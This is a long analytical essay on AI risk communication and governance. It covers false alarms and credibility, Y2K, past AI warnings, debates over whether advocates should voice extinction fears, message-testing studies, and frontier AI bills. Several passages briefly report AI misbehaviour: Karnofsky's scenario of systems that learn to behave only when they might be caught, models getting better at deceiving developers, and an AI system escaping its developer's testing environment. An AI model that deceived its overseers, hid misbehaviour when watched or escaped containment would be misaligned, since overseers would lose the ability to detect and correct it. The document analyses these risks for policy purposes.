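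### What quiet years prove

Suppose one person thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2% a year and another thinks it is 0.1%. The chance of five quiet years is 0.98^5, or about 90%, if the first is right, and 0.999^5, or about 99.5%, if the second is. Someone who began at even odds between them should now believe the higher figure with a probability of

0.904 / (0.904 + 0.995) ≈ 0.48.

Five years without the predicted harm have lowered this person's belief in the higher figure by two percentage points. At that rate, the belief would take about 114 such years to fall to 10%.

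Silence is much stronger evidence against a bolder claim. The table repeats the calculation for other yearly chances, each starting from even odds against 0.1%:

| Yearly chance claimed | Chance of five quiet years if the claim is true | Belief in the claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 48% |
| 10% | 59% | 37% |
| 50% | 3% | 3% |

This helps explain why the public may change its mind much more than the first calculation implies. An expert who says AI could cause a pandemic may mean a 2% chance each year, but a listener who hears no number may remember a prediction that one was coming soon. Five years without such a pandemic would nearly refute the prediction that listener remembers.

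The calculation also assumes that the risk is the same every year. If a catastrophe requires abilities that models don't yet have, the years before models gain those abilities provide almost no evidence about the risk afterward.

Research on weather warnings gives mixed evidence about how much false alarms reduce trust. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, report that 74% of American tornado warnings over five years were false alarms. A county's actual false-alarm rate predicted how residents responded to a warning, but it did not predict how many false alarms they thought they had heard. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no link between false-alarm rates and protective action in the southeastern United States, where residents believed the warnings were more accurate than they were. Tornado warnings are brief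 and frequent, so these results may not apply to a single warning about AI that lasts for years.

Karnofsky worried on Cold Takes that people who learn only the easily understood risks would relax too soon. They might favour going "full speed ahead" once those risks seemed smaller than they had thought. In his scenario, alarming incidents make people worry, developers train their systems to stop misbehaving, and the incidents become rarer. Everyone concludes that the problem is solved, but the systems have only learned to behave well when someone might catch them. He compares the systems to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean while hiding his doping.

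Harms that go unnoticed are a particular problem for the harm framing, because its supporters ask officials to watch for visible damage. Fewer fraud reports are decent evidence of less fraud, since most victims eventually notice that their money is gone. But if there are fewer reports of AI systems deceiving their developers, it could mean that the systems have become either more honest or better at deception.

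### Y2K and the prevention problem

A warning can also prevent the harm it predicts, and then it looks false. The best-known example is the Y2K bug. Programmers had stored years as two digits, so computers might read 2000 as 1900. The United States spent about $100 billion on the problem, and only minor faults occurred at the new year, such as late Medicare payments and trouble with a spy satellite system. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) concluded that the threat had been real and the spending necessary.

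In CBS News' *Poll*, taken on January 2, 2000, 63% of Americans credited repairs for the lack of Y2K trouble, while 32% thought the problems had never been serious. In January 2024 YouGov put a similar choice to Americans aged 30 and over. This time 14% called Y2K "a serious problem which was effectively managed", and 68% called it an exaggerated problem that wasted time and resources. The polls aren't strictly comparable. CBS telephoned a random sample, while YouGov used an online panel and combined exaggeration and waste in one answer. But those differences probably don't explain the whole gap.

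The later view is partly right. Quiggin, an economist who argued at the time that most organisations should simply fix faults as they appeared, points out in *Y2K* that countries, schools and businesses that had done little to prepare also came through safely. This surprised Americans, 70% of whom had thought major problems likely in other countries, according to Gallup. The Senate committee also recorded that forecasters in late 1998 and early 1999 expected 2 to 3% of the chips built into equipment to fail, but that tests later in 1999 put the figure at 0.001%, at least 2,000 times lower.

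Defenders of the Y2K repairs can explain why people who did little to prepare also avoided harm. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* argues that software patches released worldwide protected people who had made no effort. The Star Tribune's *20 years ago today, Y2K came and went harmlessly* adds that many other countries relied less on computers than the United States did. According to Communications of the ACM's *A Tale of Two Thousands*, serious disruption could have followed if media hype had not spurred so much work in the final months.

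The repairs were probably essential for banks and benefit agencies whose systems depended on dates, and wasteful for many small firms. Nobody can say how much of the $100 billion was wasted because, as Quiggin observes, almost no serious peer-reviewed research examined the costs and benefits. Basic records were also poor. The committee found that companies had no incentive to publicise failures, and that 32 countries officially reported no incidents although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. People would later have the same doubts about a successful AI law unless officials recorded foiled attacks and near misses while it was in force.

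It is unclear whether the supposed false alarm over Y2K damaged anyone's credibility. In YouGov's poll, more people approved than disapproved of how companies and the government had handled it, even though most thought the effort was wasteful.

Politicians may have more to fear from getting no credit for preparation. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared American disaster spending with election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparation, although the researchers estimated that $1 of preparation prevents about $15 of later damage. Voters may be short-sighted, or unable to tell which preparations work. Later research, summarised in the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, suggests that voters value preparation more than legislators assume.

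### Four AI warnings and what happened

In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that wrote convincing text, because it feared people would misuse it. This was the first well-known AI false alarm, though it was hardly a prediction, since OpenAI gave no probability or date. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers called the decision a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI releases curtailed version of GPT-2 language model*, OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, which gave it time to study the risks of each. In November it released the full model and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it also acknowledged in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that it could not be aware of every threat.

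Nobody appears to have measured whether the GPT-2 episode reduced trust in OpenAI, but people remembered it. When Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recalled that the industry had scoffed in 2019, but pointed out that Anthropic had thousands of software vulnerabilities as evidence. The memory of GPT-2 did not stop the White House from issuing its order on AI and cybersecurity two months later.

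Deepfakes, or realistic fake recordings, prompted extreme warnings. In *Book Review* (2020), a post about a book on AI risk, the blogger Scott Alexander collected warnings of an "information apocalypse" and a Brookings scenario in which a fake video could start a nuclear war. He had seen no consequence by then worse than teenagers making pornography. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, partly because so many countries were about to vote. That month a robocall imitated President Biden's voice to discourage people from voting in New Hampshire's primary. But Meta later reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had identified around that year's major elections. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that deepfakes changed few votes.

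Policy became stricter anyway. The Federal Communications Commission ruled on AI voices within weeks of the robocall, and Congress later passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act to deal with sexual images, including the kind of pornography Alexander had treated as a minor matter. No one seems to have measured whether the failed election forecasts made people doubt other warnings about AI.

In July 2023 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that without safeguards, AI might be able to supply the missing steps in a biological attack within two to three years. Three years later, no mass-casualty attack involving AI was publicly known. Amodei had forecast an ability, not an attack, and his company had added safeguards in the meantime, so the absence of an attack doesn't refute him. The laboratory trial of 2025 models is better evidence that the forecast was early, because it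 found no significant uplift for novices. Policy did not relax, as companies have kept their safeguards and three states have since passed laws that address biological weapons.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged in January 2024 that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. In November 2026 the centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, though two months earlier a critic could still have called the forecast a false alarm. Governments had already tightened their policies before that report, in response to what models could do in tests.

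These cases provide little evidence that one failed warning makes the next less credible. They are also a weak test of that idea, because nobody surveyed the same people before and after, and the public kept getting new reasons to worry as new models came out. If AI progress had stalled in 2024, the same mistakes might have hurt credibility more.

### Whether concrete claims are riskier

Alexander worried that AI safety advocates who joined every panic about current technology would have no credibility left when they needed it. He noted that a modest claim about the present can be harder to defend than an extreme one about the future. Someone who predicts 75 degrees in San Francisco tomorrow, when the forecast is 59, is more likely to be wrong than someone who warns of runaway warming in a century. But he doubted that advocates would suffer for their errors, because he thought society rarely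 punishes people for being wrong.

Distant claims have a different weakness, which is that they take years to test. In 2023 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted smarter-than-human AI within five to 20 years, which nobody can refute before 2043. Listeners may reasonably distrust a warning if its author can keep postponing the date. *AI 2027* put a year in its title, and *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping* complained in 2025 that the expected date had already slipped to 2028 and then 2029. *Consider chilling out in 2028* proposes that people who work on AI risk rethink their approach if that year arrives without "actual manifest doom".

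In late 2024, a defender of the AI safety movement asked on social media for specific predictions of catastrophe that had already failed, and received none. The request reached fewer than 10,000 people, so it could easily have missed some failed predictions. Critics had mostly cited regulatory proposals as if they were forecasts. Some proposals made this reading understandable. In 2023, The Future Society recommended strict duties for models trained with as few as 10^23 operations, arguing that they could pose an existential risk if badly misaligned, although Meta had already released a model above that threshold. The same defender accepted that the charge of crying wolf would be fair if no AI able to disempower humanity appeared within ten years.

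Mistaken predictions about concrete harms should damage credibility less than mistaken predictions about AGI, because being wrong about election videos has no bearing on whether a novice can assemble a virus. The damage is easiest to contain when different experts make the different claims. An organisation that campaigns on deepfakes, bioweapons and cyberattacks in turn risks its whole reputation on each one, especially if people already suspect it of having a larger motive. Laws are also less vulnerable when they are justified by more than one harm. If Congress justified a testing agency only by the threat of bioweapons, the agency would be vulnerable after ten years without an attack, whereas one that also tested for cyberattacks would have had plenty of results to point to in 2026.

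Concrete claims are more likely to prove embarrassingly wrong soon, but they are also more likely to leave time to recover from the error. If a claim about AGI failed, it would probably do so later and discredit more of the people who had relied on it.

### How to make a warning that can survive being wrong

Sensible warnings will often be about harms that never happen. A $1 million precaution that would prevent a $100 million loss is worth taking whenever the chance of that loss is above 1%. Near that threshold, about 99 of every 100 precautions will turn out to be unnecessary, even when people follow this rule perfectly.

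Bolton and Katok (2018), in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, tested how best to give such advice. Students played 100 rounds of a game in which they could pay 25 or 75 tokens, depending on their group, to avoid a possible loss of 100. Some saw the probability of the loss in each round, some received a flat recommendation, some got both, and some got neither. Flat recommendations worked well when the best choice was the one players would usually make, but less well when it was not, because false alarms weakened trust more when the advice had sounded certain. Giving both the probability and the recommendation kept most of the benefits of each.

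In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had people decide whether to salt icy roads. Adding a probability to the forecast improved their decisions and their willingness to follow advice, but slightly reducing false alarms did not. Advocates may therefore gain more from stating their uncertainty than from dropping a few of their weaker warnings.

Probabilities also let outsiders check a forecaster's record. One 5% warning that does not come true proves very little. If a group makes 20 independent warnings at 5% each, there is a 36% chance that none will come true. With 100 such warnings, the chance falls to 0.6%, so if none came true, that would be good evidence that the group exaggerates.

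Predicted dates need the same care. According to *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping*, Amodei predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months. This did not happen, and Amodei then defended the claim as true of many teams at Anthropic and some other companies. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories. A range of dates with a probability for each would have been easier to defend.

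Leading indicators, which are smaller events that should come before a disaster, make quiet years more informative. Suppose a serious foiled plot would occur in one year out of five if the yearly risk of catastrophe were 2%, but in one year out of a hundred if the risk were 0.1%. Starting from even odds between the two, five years without a foiled plot would alone lower the probability of the higher risk to about 26%, while five years without a catastrophe would lower it only to 48%. The public can fairly judge advocates who name such indicators in advance, provided that someone reports the plots.

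Officials can also tie rules to evidence, so that keeping a rule doesn't depend on people still being afraid. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* did this informally in August 2019. The company planned to release the full model within months, but said it might reconsider if a partner's findings or malicious use of the smaller version gave it reason to. A biosecurity rule could similarly require stricter access controls if a laboratory trial found that a model raised novices' success rate by ten percentage points, and relax them if two large trials ruled out a gain of that size. When an alarm proves false, the agency that raised it should explain why, since the UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises that openness can help preserve trust in both the message and its source.

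## Whether advocates should state their larger fear

Admitting mistakes does little for trust if people doubt that an advocate's stated reasons are the real ones. This is a problem for tactical advocates, who fear AGI most but talk to legislators about bioweapons. Some of their allies think they should stop.

### The case for candour

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, Leahy and Alfour (2023), of the AI company Conjecture, accused much of the AI safety movement of deceiving the public. They had met many people who thought AGI development should stop but publicly backed milder measures because calling for a stop would reduce their influence. Their main example was support for responsible scaling policies, in which companies promise stronger safeguards as their models improve.

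Leahy and Alfour consider hiding a belief "in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things" to be lying, whatever the motive. In their account, politicians and journalists came to believe that safety experts were comfortable with continued development, so AI companies could treat anyone who wanted a halt as an extremist.

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, made a similar complaint about legislation in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He had advised people drafting SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, to say openly that AI threatened human extinction and to shape the bill around that threat. One drafter later took the veto as proof that the advice was wrong, since a slightly milder bill might have passed. Soares thought the message had failed because politicians saw an attempt to regulate an ordinary industry. Senator Ted Cruz was warning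 that regulation would put America behind China, and JD Vance that it would protect established companies. If the bill's supporters really expected everyone to die, Soares wrote, a request for annual reports would look "fishy".

SB 1047 was tougher than that description suggests, because it could also have kept dangerous models off the market. Soares concedes that the veto fits both explanations. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, replied that he couldn't see who would have switched from opposing the bill to supporting a stronger one. Soares recalled thinking that his version would be less likely to pass but would do more for the debate that followed. SB 53 passed a year later, but its success doesn't settle the argument, because it covers loss of control without mentioning extinction and imposes lighter duties.

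At one dinner, Soares encouraged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official, but their boldest warning was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity was a much bigger worry, and that it could start within three years. Soares also worries that an advocate who talks only about bioweapons this year may exasperate officials by returning next year to say that everyone could die.

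His main evidence that people will listen is the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They asked roughly seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five praised the book strongly and a sixth gave a qualified statement. However, most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book in private would do so in public. Praising a book is also less risky for a politician than voting for a law.

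*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), by the head of the French organisation CeSIA, describes a case in which silence about risks affected what advocates asked for. About ten civil society groups, most of which had signed a call for international "red lines" on AI, wrote a joint submission to an international consultation. They feared that officials would stop reading if it named a risk the officials doubted, so the final text named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks. CeSIA declined to sign. An official could agree with the whole submission and still not know what to prohibit.

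The essay also counts words in 1,534 submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI. "Cyber" appears in 518 of them, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. These counts are weaker evidence of self-censorship, because many of the organisations may not share the fear.

### Choosing a reason or hiding one

Most politics involves choosing which true reason to emphasise. Eli Tyre, who had interviewed policy workers while evaluating a grant, discussed this choice in a reply to Leahy and Alfour. He guessed that most people who promote AI regulation by warning about bioweapons consider them a real danger but fear an AI takeover more. Tyre found leaving out the larger fear worrying but didn't call it a lie. He would call it one if somebody asked them directly about a takeover and they implied that the risk was lower than they believed.

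People can fear both. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to choose the three kinds of risk that concerned them most over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, and dangerous capabilities were not far behind with 21.6%.

An advocate can honestly support a second-best policy. One reply to Leahy and Alfour describes someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigns for $15 because it could pass. That person deceives nobody unless they deny wanting $20. Coalition members also don't need to have the same reasons for supporting a policy. A teachers' union and a conservative think tank both backed the CHATBOT Act without having to adopt each other's view of childhood. Soares accepts this kind of cooperation. He would have advocates tell a senator what they believe, offer to explain it, and meanwhile work with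 the senator wherever their interests overlap.

Whether an omission is misleading depends mostly on what the listener expects to hear. Daniel Filan, another commenter on Leahy and Alfour's essay, pointed out that if he took iron supplements and didn't mention it, people would believe something false about his diet, yet nobody would call that lying. If a senator asks whether DNA screening works, an advocate can answer without mentioning a fear of AI takeover, because the senator expects to hear only about screening. But if the senator asks what worries the advocate most about AI, "bioweapons" would be a false answer from someone who mainly fears a takeover.

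Whether an advocate misleads legislators also depends on the rule proposed. An advocate who would still want DNA screening if AGI were impossible can honestly defend it as protection against terrorists. But if the same advocate tells legislators that a register of every large data centre is for catching terrorists, and wants it mainly so that a later government can shut the data centres down, legislators would be voting without knowing its main purpose. A useful test is whether the advocate would still want the rule, in the same form, without the larger fear.

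A 2023 Senate hearing shows how hard it can be to judge whether someone is concealing a larger fear. Senator Gary Peters asked what risk AGI posed and how soon it might matter. Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, said he didn't know and recommended audits and controls on computing that would make sense whatever the answer. One commenter on Leahy and Alfour's essay thought this fell well short of Matheny's real views. Another thought he was expressing uncertainty about when AGI would arrive, and a third thought he had avoided the question without lying. His private estimate is unknown, so the exchange can't show that he concealed one.

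*On lies and liars*, a follow-up by one of Conjecture's two essayists, applies the word "lie" to anything that predictably leaves people more wrong about the world or about what the speaker thinks. That definition covers much ordinary tact, but it identifies a problem that is easy to miss when judging one person at a time. Suppose an official has ten expert advisers, eight of whom consider an AI takeover a serious risk, and each of the eight has a one in eight chance of mentioning it. On average, the official hears about it from one adviser and may reasonably take that person for an eccentric. The official is then wrong about what experts think, even though nobody has said anything false.

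The accusation of lying can be unfair. Paul Christiano, a researcher whom Leahy and Alfour singled out, replied that he often said the risk would be lower if the world built AI later and more slowly. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, doubted that the people accused held the view attributed to them, because many thought other policies could reduce the risk enough. Advocates who ask others to be open about their beliefs should be as open about their own affiliations. Around the time of this dispute, ControlAI was campaigning against responsible scaling policies without saying who ran it, and its website later named a Conjecture employee as director.

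Advocates can also be honest about a fear without committing to a particular remedy. One commenter, evhub, wrote that he would press a button to stop AGI progress for 50 years if he had one, but didn't think a general pause would be good government policy. He compared the situation to climate change, where he thought scientists had helped by saying publicly that the danger was real, but pressure on them to endorse shrinking the economy had hurt.

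### Charges of a hidden agenda

Opponents of AI regulation often attack the motives behind it. In a June 2023 essay, the investor Marc Andreessen compared people who sincerely feared AI to the Baptists who supported Prohibition, and companies that hoped to gain from regulation to the bootleggers who profited from the ban. Vance, then a senator, warned that regulation would "entrench the tech incumbents". On October 14, 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it, and it may use them to keep out competitors. In 2026, Transformer reported that Andreessen had dismissed efforts to communicate AI risks as "propaganda" funded by "unaccountable dark money".

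Biosecurity research has attracted the same suspicion. *Propaganda or Science* argues that Open Philanthropy funded almost all the bad papers it examined on bioterrorism and openly released models, and that this research would reach the same conclusion whatever the facts were. Later results don't fit that prediction well, since RAND's trial in early 2024 and Active Site's laboratory trial both found no significant uplift. But the essay also demands evidence that a model adds something to what a terrorist could already find, which is a reasonable scientific standard whoever funds the research.

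Being open about their larger fear protects advocates against some of these charges. If an advocate has already said that bioweapons are their second-largest worry, an opponent can't embarrass them by revealing the largest. John Sherman, who runs a group that campaigns on extinction risk, told Transformer that extinction was his primary concern but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination", such as worries about children and data centres. Because he said this publicly, people can't accuse him of hiding his plan, though they may still dislike it.

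Stating the larger fear offers much less protection against a charge of financial self-interest. Sacks made that charge in response to Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who had just published an essay about his own fear of the technology. A company can be sincerely afraid and still benefit from rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Changing the rules to put less burden on those competitors is a better answer than admitting the fear. California, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for the largest developers.

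Some people in the field understand the suspicion. Transformer reports that in a survey of AI safety experts two years earlier, the researcher Richard Ngo observed that outsiders can't easily tell how far to trust people's stated motives when acting on those motives leads to the same results as deliberately seeking power. Private meetings with officials make motives even harder to judge, especially if advocates discuss AGI with security officials but only chatbots with parents. A simple precaution is to avoid telling either audience anything that would make the other feel deceived.

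### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Another reason some advocates keep quiet about extinction is that they expect talk of it to draw attention away from harms such as discrimination and fraud. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three online experiments with 10,800 people. The experiments recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

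The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, another read five about its immediate risks, a third read five about its benefits, and the fourth read nothing. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, or how serious those outcomes would be. The table compares people who read about existential risks with those who read nothing. An asterisk marks a result that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

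| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harms (1 to 5) | +0.28* | Not asked | +0.25* |
| AI can cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18* | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Immediate harms are likely (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harms would have a large impact (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Reading about extinction made people somewhat more likely to think AI could cause it, and didn't consistently make them less concerned about immediate harms. The only sign of distraction was the fall of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in June. Every group still considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than extinction, and more likely to do so.

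This is good evidence against the idea that members of the public have a fixed supply of worry about AI, but it doesn't show how a committee divides its time. A legislature that holds only one hearing on AI this year has to choose a subject. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that funding, expertise and regulators' attention could still shift towards speculative dangers. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) accepts that a warning could cause some distraction if it is very abstract, concerns only future systems and explicitly plays down current harms.

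### Which warnings win support

A message may fail to move people to act even if it doesn't weaken their other concerns. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) argues that campaigners should start with everyday harms. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while those about existential risk came last in every demographic group. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to grasp, and can't connect extinction to their own lives.

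A larger British trial produced a similar ranking. In March 2026 the research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms and measured how willing they were to act. According to *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a technology founder, environmental harms scored 100 on the trial's index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. Over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. The index doesn't measure what kind of law people would support once mobilised. Someone angry about a data centre's water use might want the company to build it elsewhere, which would not make the models safer.

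A former worker at PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, found that support doesn't always carry over from one concern to another. In a comment on Soares's essay, the worker said they had expected people who joined for other reasons to accept the extinction argument eventually. But when the organisers of an 80,000-member Facebook group for artists opposed to generative AI shared PauseAI's material, nobody responded. Campaigns about copyright also attracted little attention. The worker now wants every campaign to put extinction first. This was one organisation's experience, and the artists may have disliked the call to pause AI more than the reason for it.

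Campaigners can also combine near-term harms with the larger fear. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes focus groups of liberal and conservative men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The message that worked with both liberals and conservatives began with jobs, data centres and harm to children. It then moved to the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face, future catastrophes, including AI acting alone, and finally what governments should do. The result suggests that an advocate can start with a familiar harm and still reach the larger fear in the same conversation, though focus groups like these can't show whether the order mattered.

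People who choose to hear the full argument can become more worried. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard talk about Soares and Yudkowsky's book. The respondents' median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Among those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised their estimate, and 20% lowered it. But the audience was already unusually worried, and the survey had no comparison group.

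Wording may matter less when people already favour regulation. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. The institute described the standards as preventing AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control, so the poll can't show whether the concrete harm or the larger fear persuaded people. But mentioning loss of control clearly didn't stop most of them from supporting the standards.

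Climate change is the closest comparison, because campaigners have tried to make a distant global danger feel personal by presenting it as a health threat. Myers, Nisbet and colleagues (2012), in *A public health frame arouses hopeful emotions about climate change*, had Americans read articles about climate change as an environmental, health or national security problem. The health version was the most likely to make readers feel hopeful, while the security version risked angering people who already doubted climate change. But hopeful readers don't necessarily support a policy. Bernauer and McGrath (2016), in *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, ran two experiments with 1,675 people and found that stressing health, jobs or community instead of climate risks did little to increase support.

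The comparison probably makes the harm framing look better than it is. Burning less coal reduces both lung disease and warming, so a campaigner can use either reason to argue for the same policy. With AI, different reasons often lead to different policies. Break reminders for teenagers, for example, do nothing to contain a superhuman system, so an advocate who wins support for them still has to win support for containment.

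### What surveys can't show about officials

Fear of AI is no longer unusual, so an advocate who says future AI could threaten human survival is unlikely to shock most voters. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But people who tell pollsters they are worried about AI can still vote on other issues, such as food prices.

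Officials may react differently from voters. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* surveyed 1,741 registered voters in February 2026. When asked to weigh AI regulation directly against the risk of America losing its lead in AI, they consistently chose regulation. President Trump, Cruz and Sacks have argued that regulation risks giving up that lead. A message that makes voters cautious could therefore fail to persuade the officials who control budgets and export rules.

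Researchers have rarely asked American officials about AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) found only one earlier study of policymakers' opinions, a survey of 690 local officials about technologies such as self-driving cars and robotic surgery. Local officials' views may be a good indication of how a city would use AI, but these officials can't start a national programme to build AGI.

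None of these experiments tests Karnofsky's worry that officials who learn how powerful AGI could be will want to build it first. People can fear extinction and still want to build AGI, as Musk and Altman did when they founded OpenAI, so measuring concern about extinction wouldn't test it either. A direct test would randomly assign legislative and defence staff to a briefing on bioweapons, on loss of control or on both, and then ask what they would fund. The options would have to include a crash programme to build AGI as well as safety rules, since the same briefing could increase support for both. Even a well-run trial might miss the most important reaction, because the decision to race could rest with a few people who would never take part.

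## Rules that can be revised as AI systems improve

Legislators who pass an AI law because of bioweapons or cyberattacks can't list every danger that later systems will bring. How well the law works as AI changes depends on whether officials can revise it and whether anyone tells them it needs revising. The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois each provide for some of this, while Congress spent the second half of 2026 arguing over a federal version.

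### Who can rewrite the definitions

California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of frontier models and developers every year from 2027 and recommend changes, but only the legislature can make them. This keeps the decision with elected politicians, but changes take longer. Most California laws take effect in the January after the governor signs them, so a recommendation made at the start of 2027 would usually change nothing before 2028. The old definitions stay in place if legislators are busy or companies lobby against the change.

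The Future of Privacy Forum points out that New York's law provides the power to make rules. The new office in the Department of Financial Services can choose to fill in details that the legislature left open, without waiting for a vote. For example, it could specify what evidence of deception a company has to report. But it couldn't lower the casualty threshold from 50 to ten, because an agency's rules can't contradict the act that authorises them.

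The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. Under the July text, a new Commerce Department official would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, and would then review them at least once a year. The official would have to publish each proposed rule for comment before adopting it.

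That official could update companies' duties on catastrophic risk, but not the bill's definition of it. The definition closely follows California's, including the requirement that the harm come from a single incident. If the danger turned out to be a gradual transfer of decisions to AI, Congress would have to amend the law to cover it.

### How officials find out

Regulators need to know about incidents to respond to them. The state laws require a developer to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The July bill drops that condition and covers any theft of a frontier model's weights, so developers would have to report many near misses. A statement in Rep. Lori Trahan's press release called an AI system's recent escape from its developer's testing environment "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". The statement apparently referred to OpenAI's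 breach of Hugging Face, which California officials judged to be below their reporting threshold.

The bill doesn't define loss of control, however. A company could take it to mean that nobody can shut the model down, which would exclude a model that engineers stopped after two days. If officials counted every ignored instruction instead, they would struggle to keep up, because the bill requires them to review each report a developer sends.

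Reporting also comes after the event. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, pushed to add language on model containment to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). He wanted a committee to take up the bill in September.

For models that a company uses only internally, officials depend on regular summaries of the company's own risk assessments. In California, large developers send these every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The July bill would require the government to agree to any other schedule, so a company could not decide on its own to send them only once a year. Under either rule, a company that never checks its models for deception has no findings on deception to summarise.

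Employees can fill some of these gaps if they can speak without losing their jobs. Obernolte and Trahan's first version, a June discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, would have barred AI companies from retaliating against staff and contractors who reported violations of federal AI law. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of that draft, workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay. California and Illinois go further in one respect by requiring frontier developers to tell covered staff about their rights and give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally.

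The July bill left these protections out. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, objects that employees could still use the bill's confidential reporting channel but "just can't keep their job afterward". That slightly overstates the problem, since state whistleblower laws would probably still apply. California's frontier law protects employees who assess or manage these risks, but an engineer in another role might have to rely on more general laws.

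Even the June wording protected only people who reported a violation. An employee who notices a danger that the rules don't cover has no violation to report, yet officials revising the rules need to hear from that employee more than from almost anyone else.

### Checking a model more than once

An audit can go out of date when a company discovers a new ability in its model or gives the model new tools. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, but these check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. The July bill would also have auditors judge whether the framework is good enough. Developers in the bill's highest tier, with more than $5 billion in revenue, would have to hire an independent verification organization, an outside auditor licensed by the government.

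These auditors would report at least every six months. If new abilities undermined an earlier finding that the company was managing its risks, the auditor would have seven days to tell the company and the government. The company would then have seven days to describe its response, and the auditor another seven to say whether that response was adequate. Officials could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a safety incident.

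The bill would penalise a company that failed to reply to its auditor, but it doesn't plainly require the company to take the auditor's advice. Officials might be able to add that duty through rules on corrective action. Without it, a company could reply that it planned to do nothing, and the government's main remaining option would be an emergency order.

Officials would also have to revoke an auditor's licence if advances in technology made its methods obsolete. That's a useful safeguard if there are plenty of auditors, but with only two or three, revoking a licence could leave a developer with nobody to assess it, so officials might tolerate outdated methods.

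The system would also start slowly. The duty to hire an auditor begins one year after officials license the first auditor with room for a client, so it would never begin if they licensed no one. If Congress passed the bill on January 1, 2027, and officials took the full 180 days to write the licensing rules and another 90 to approve an applicant, a developer could wait until late September 2028 to hire an auditor. The first report might not arrive until the spring of 2029.

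### Stopping a model

Neither California's frontier law nor New York's allows officials to order a developer to stop using a model. The July bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

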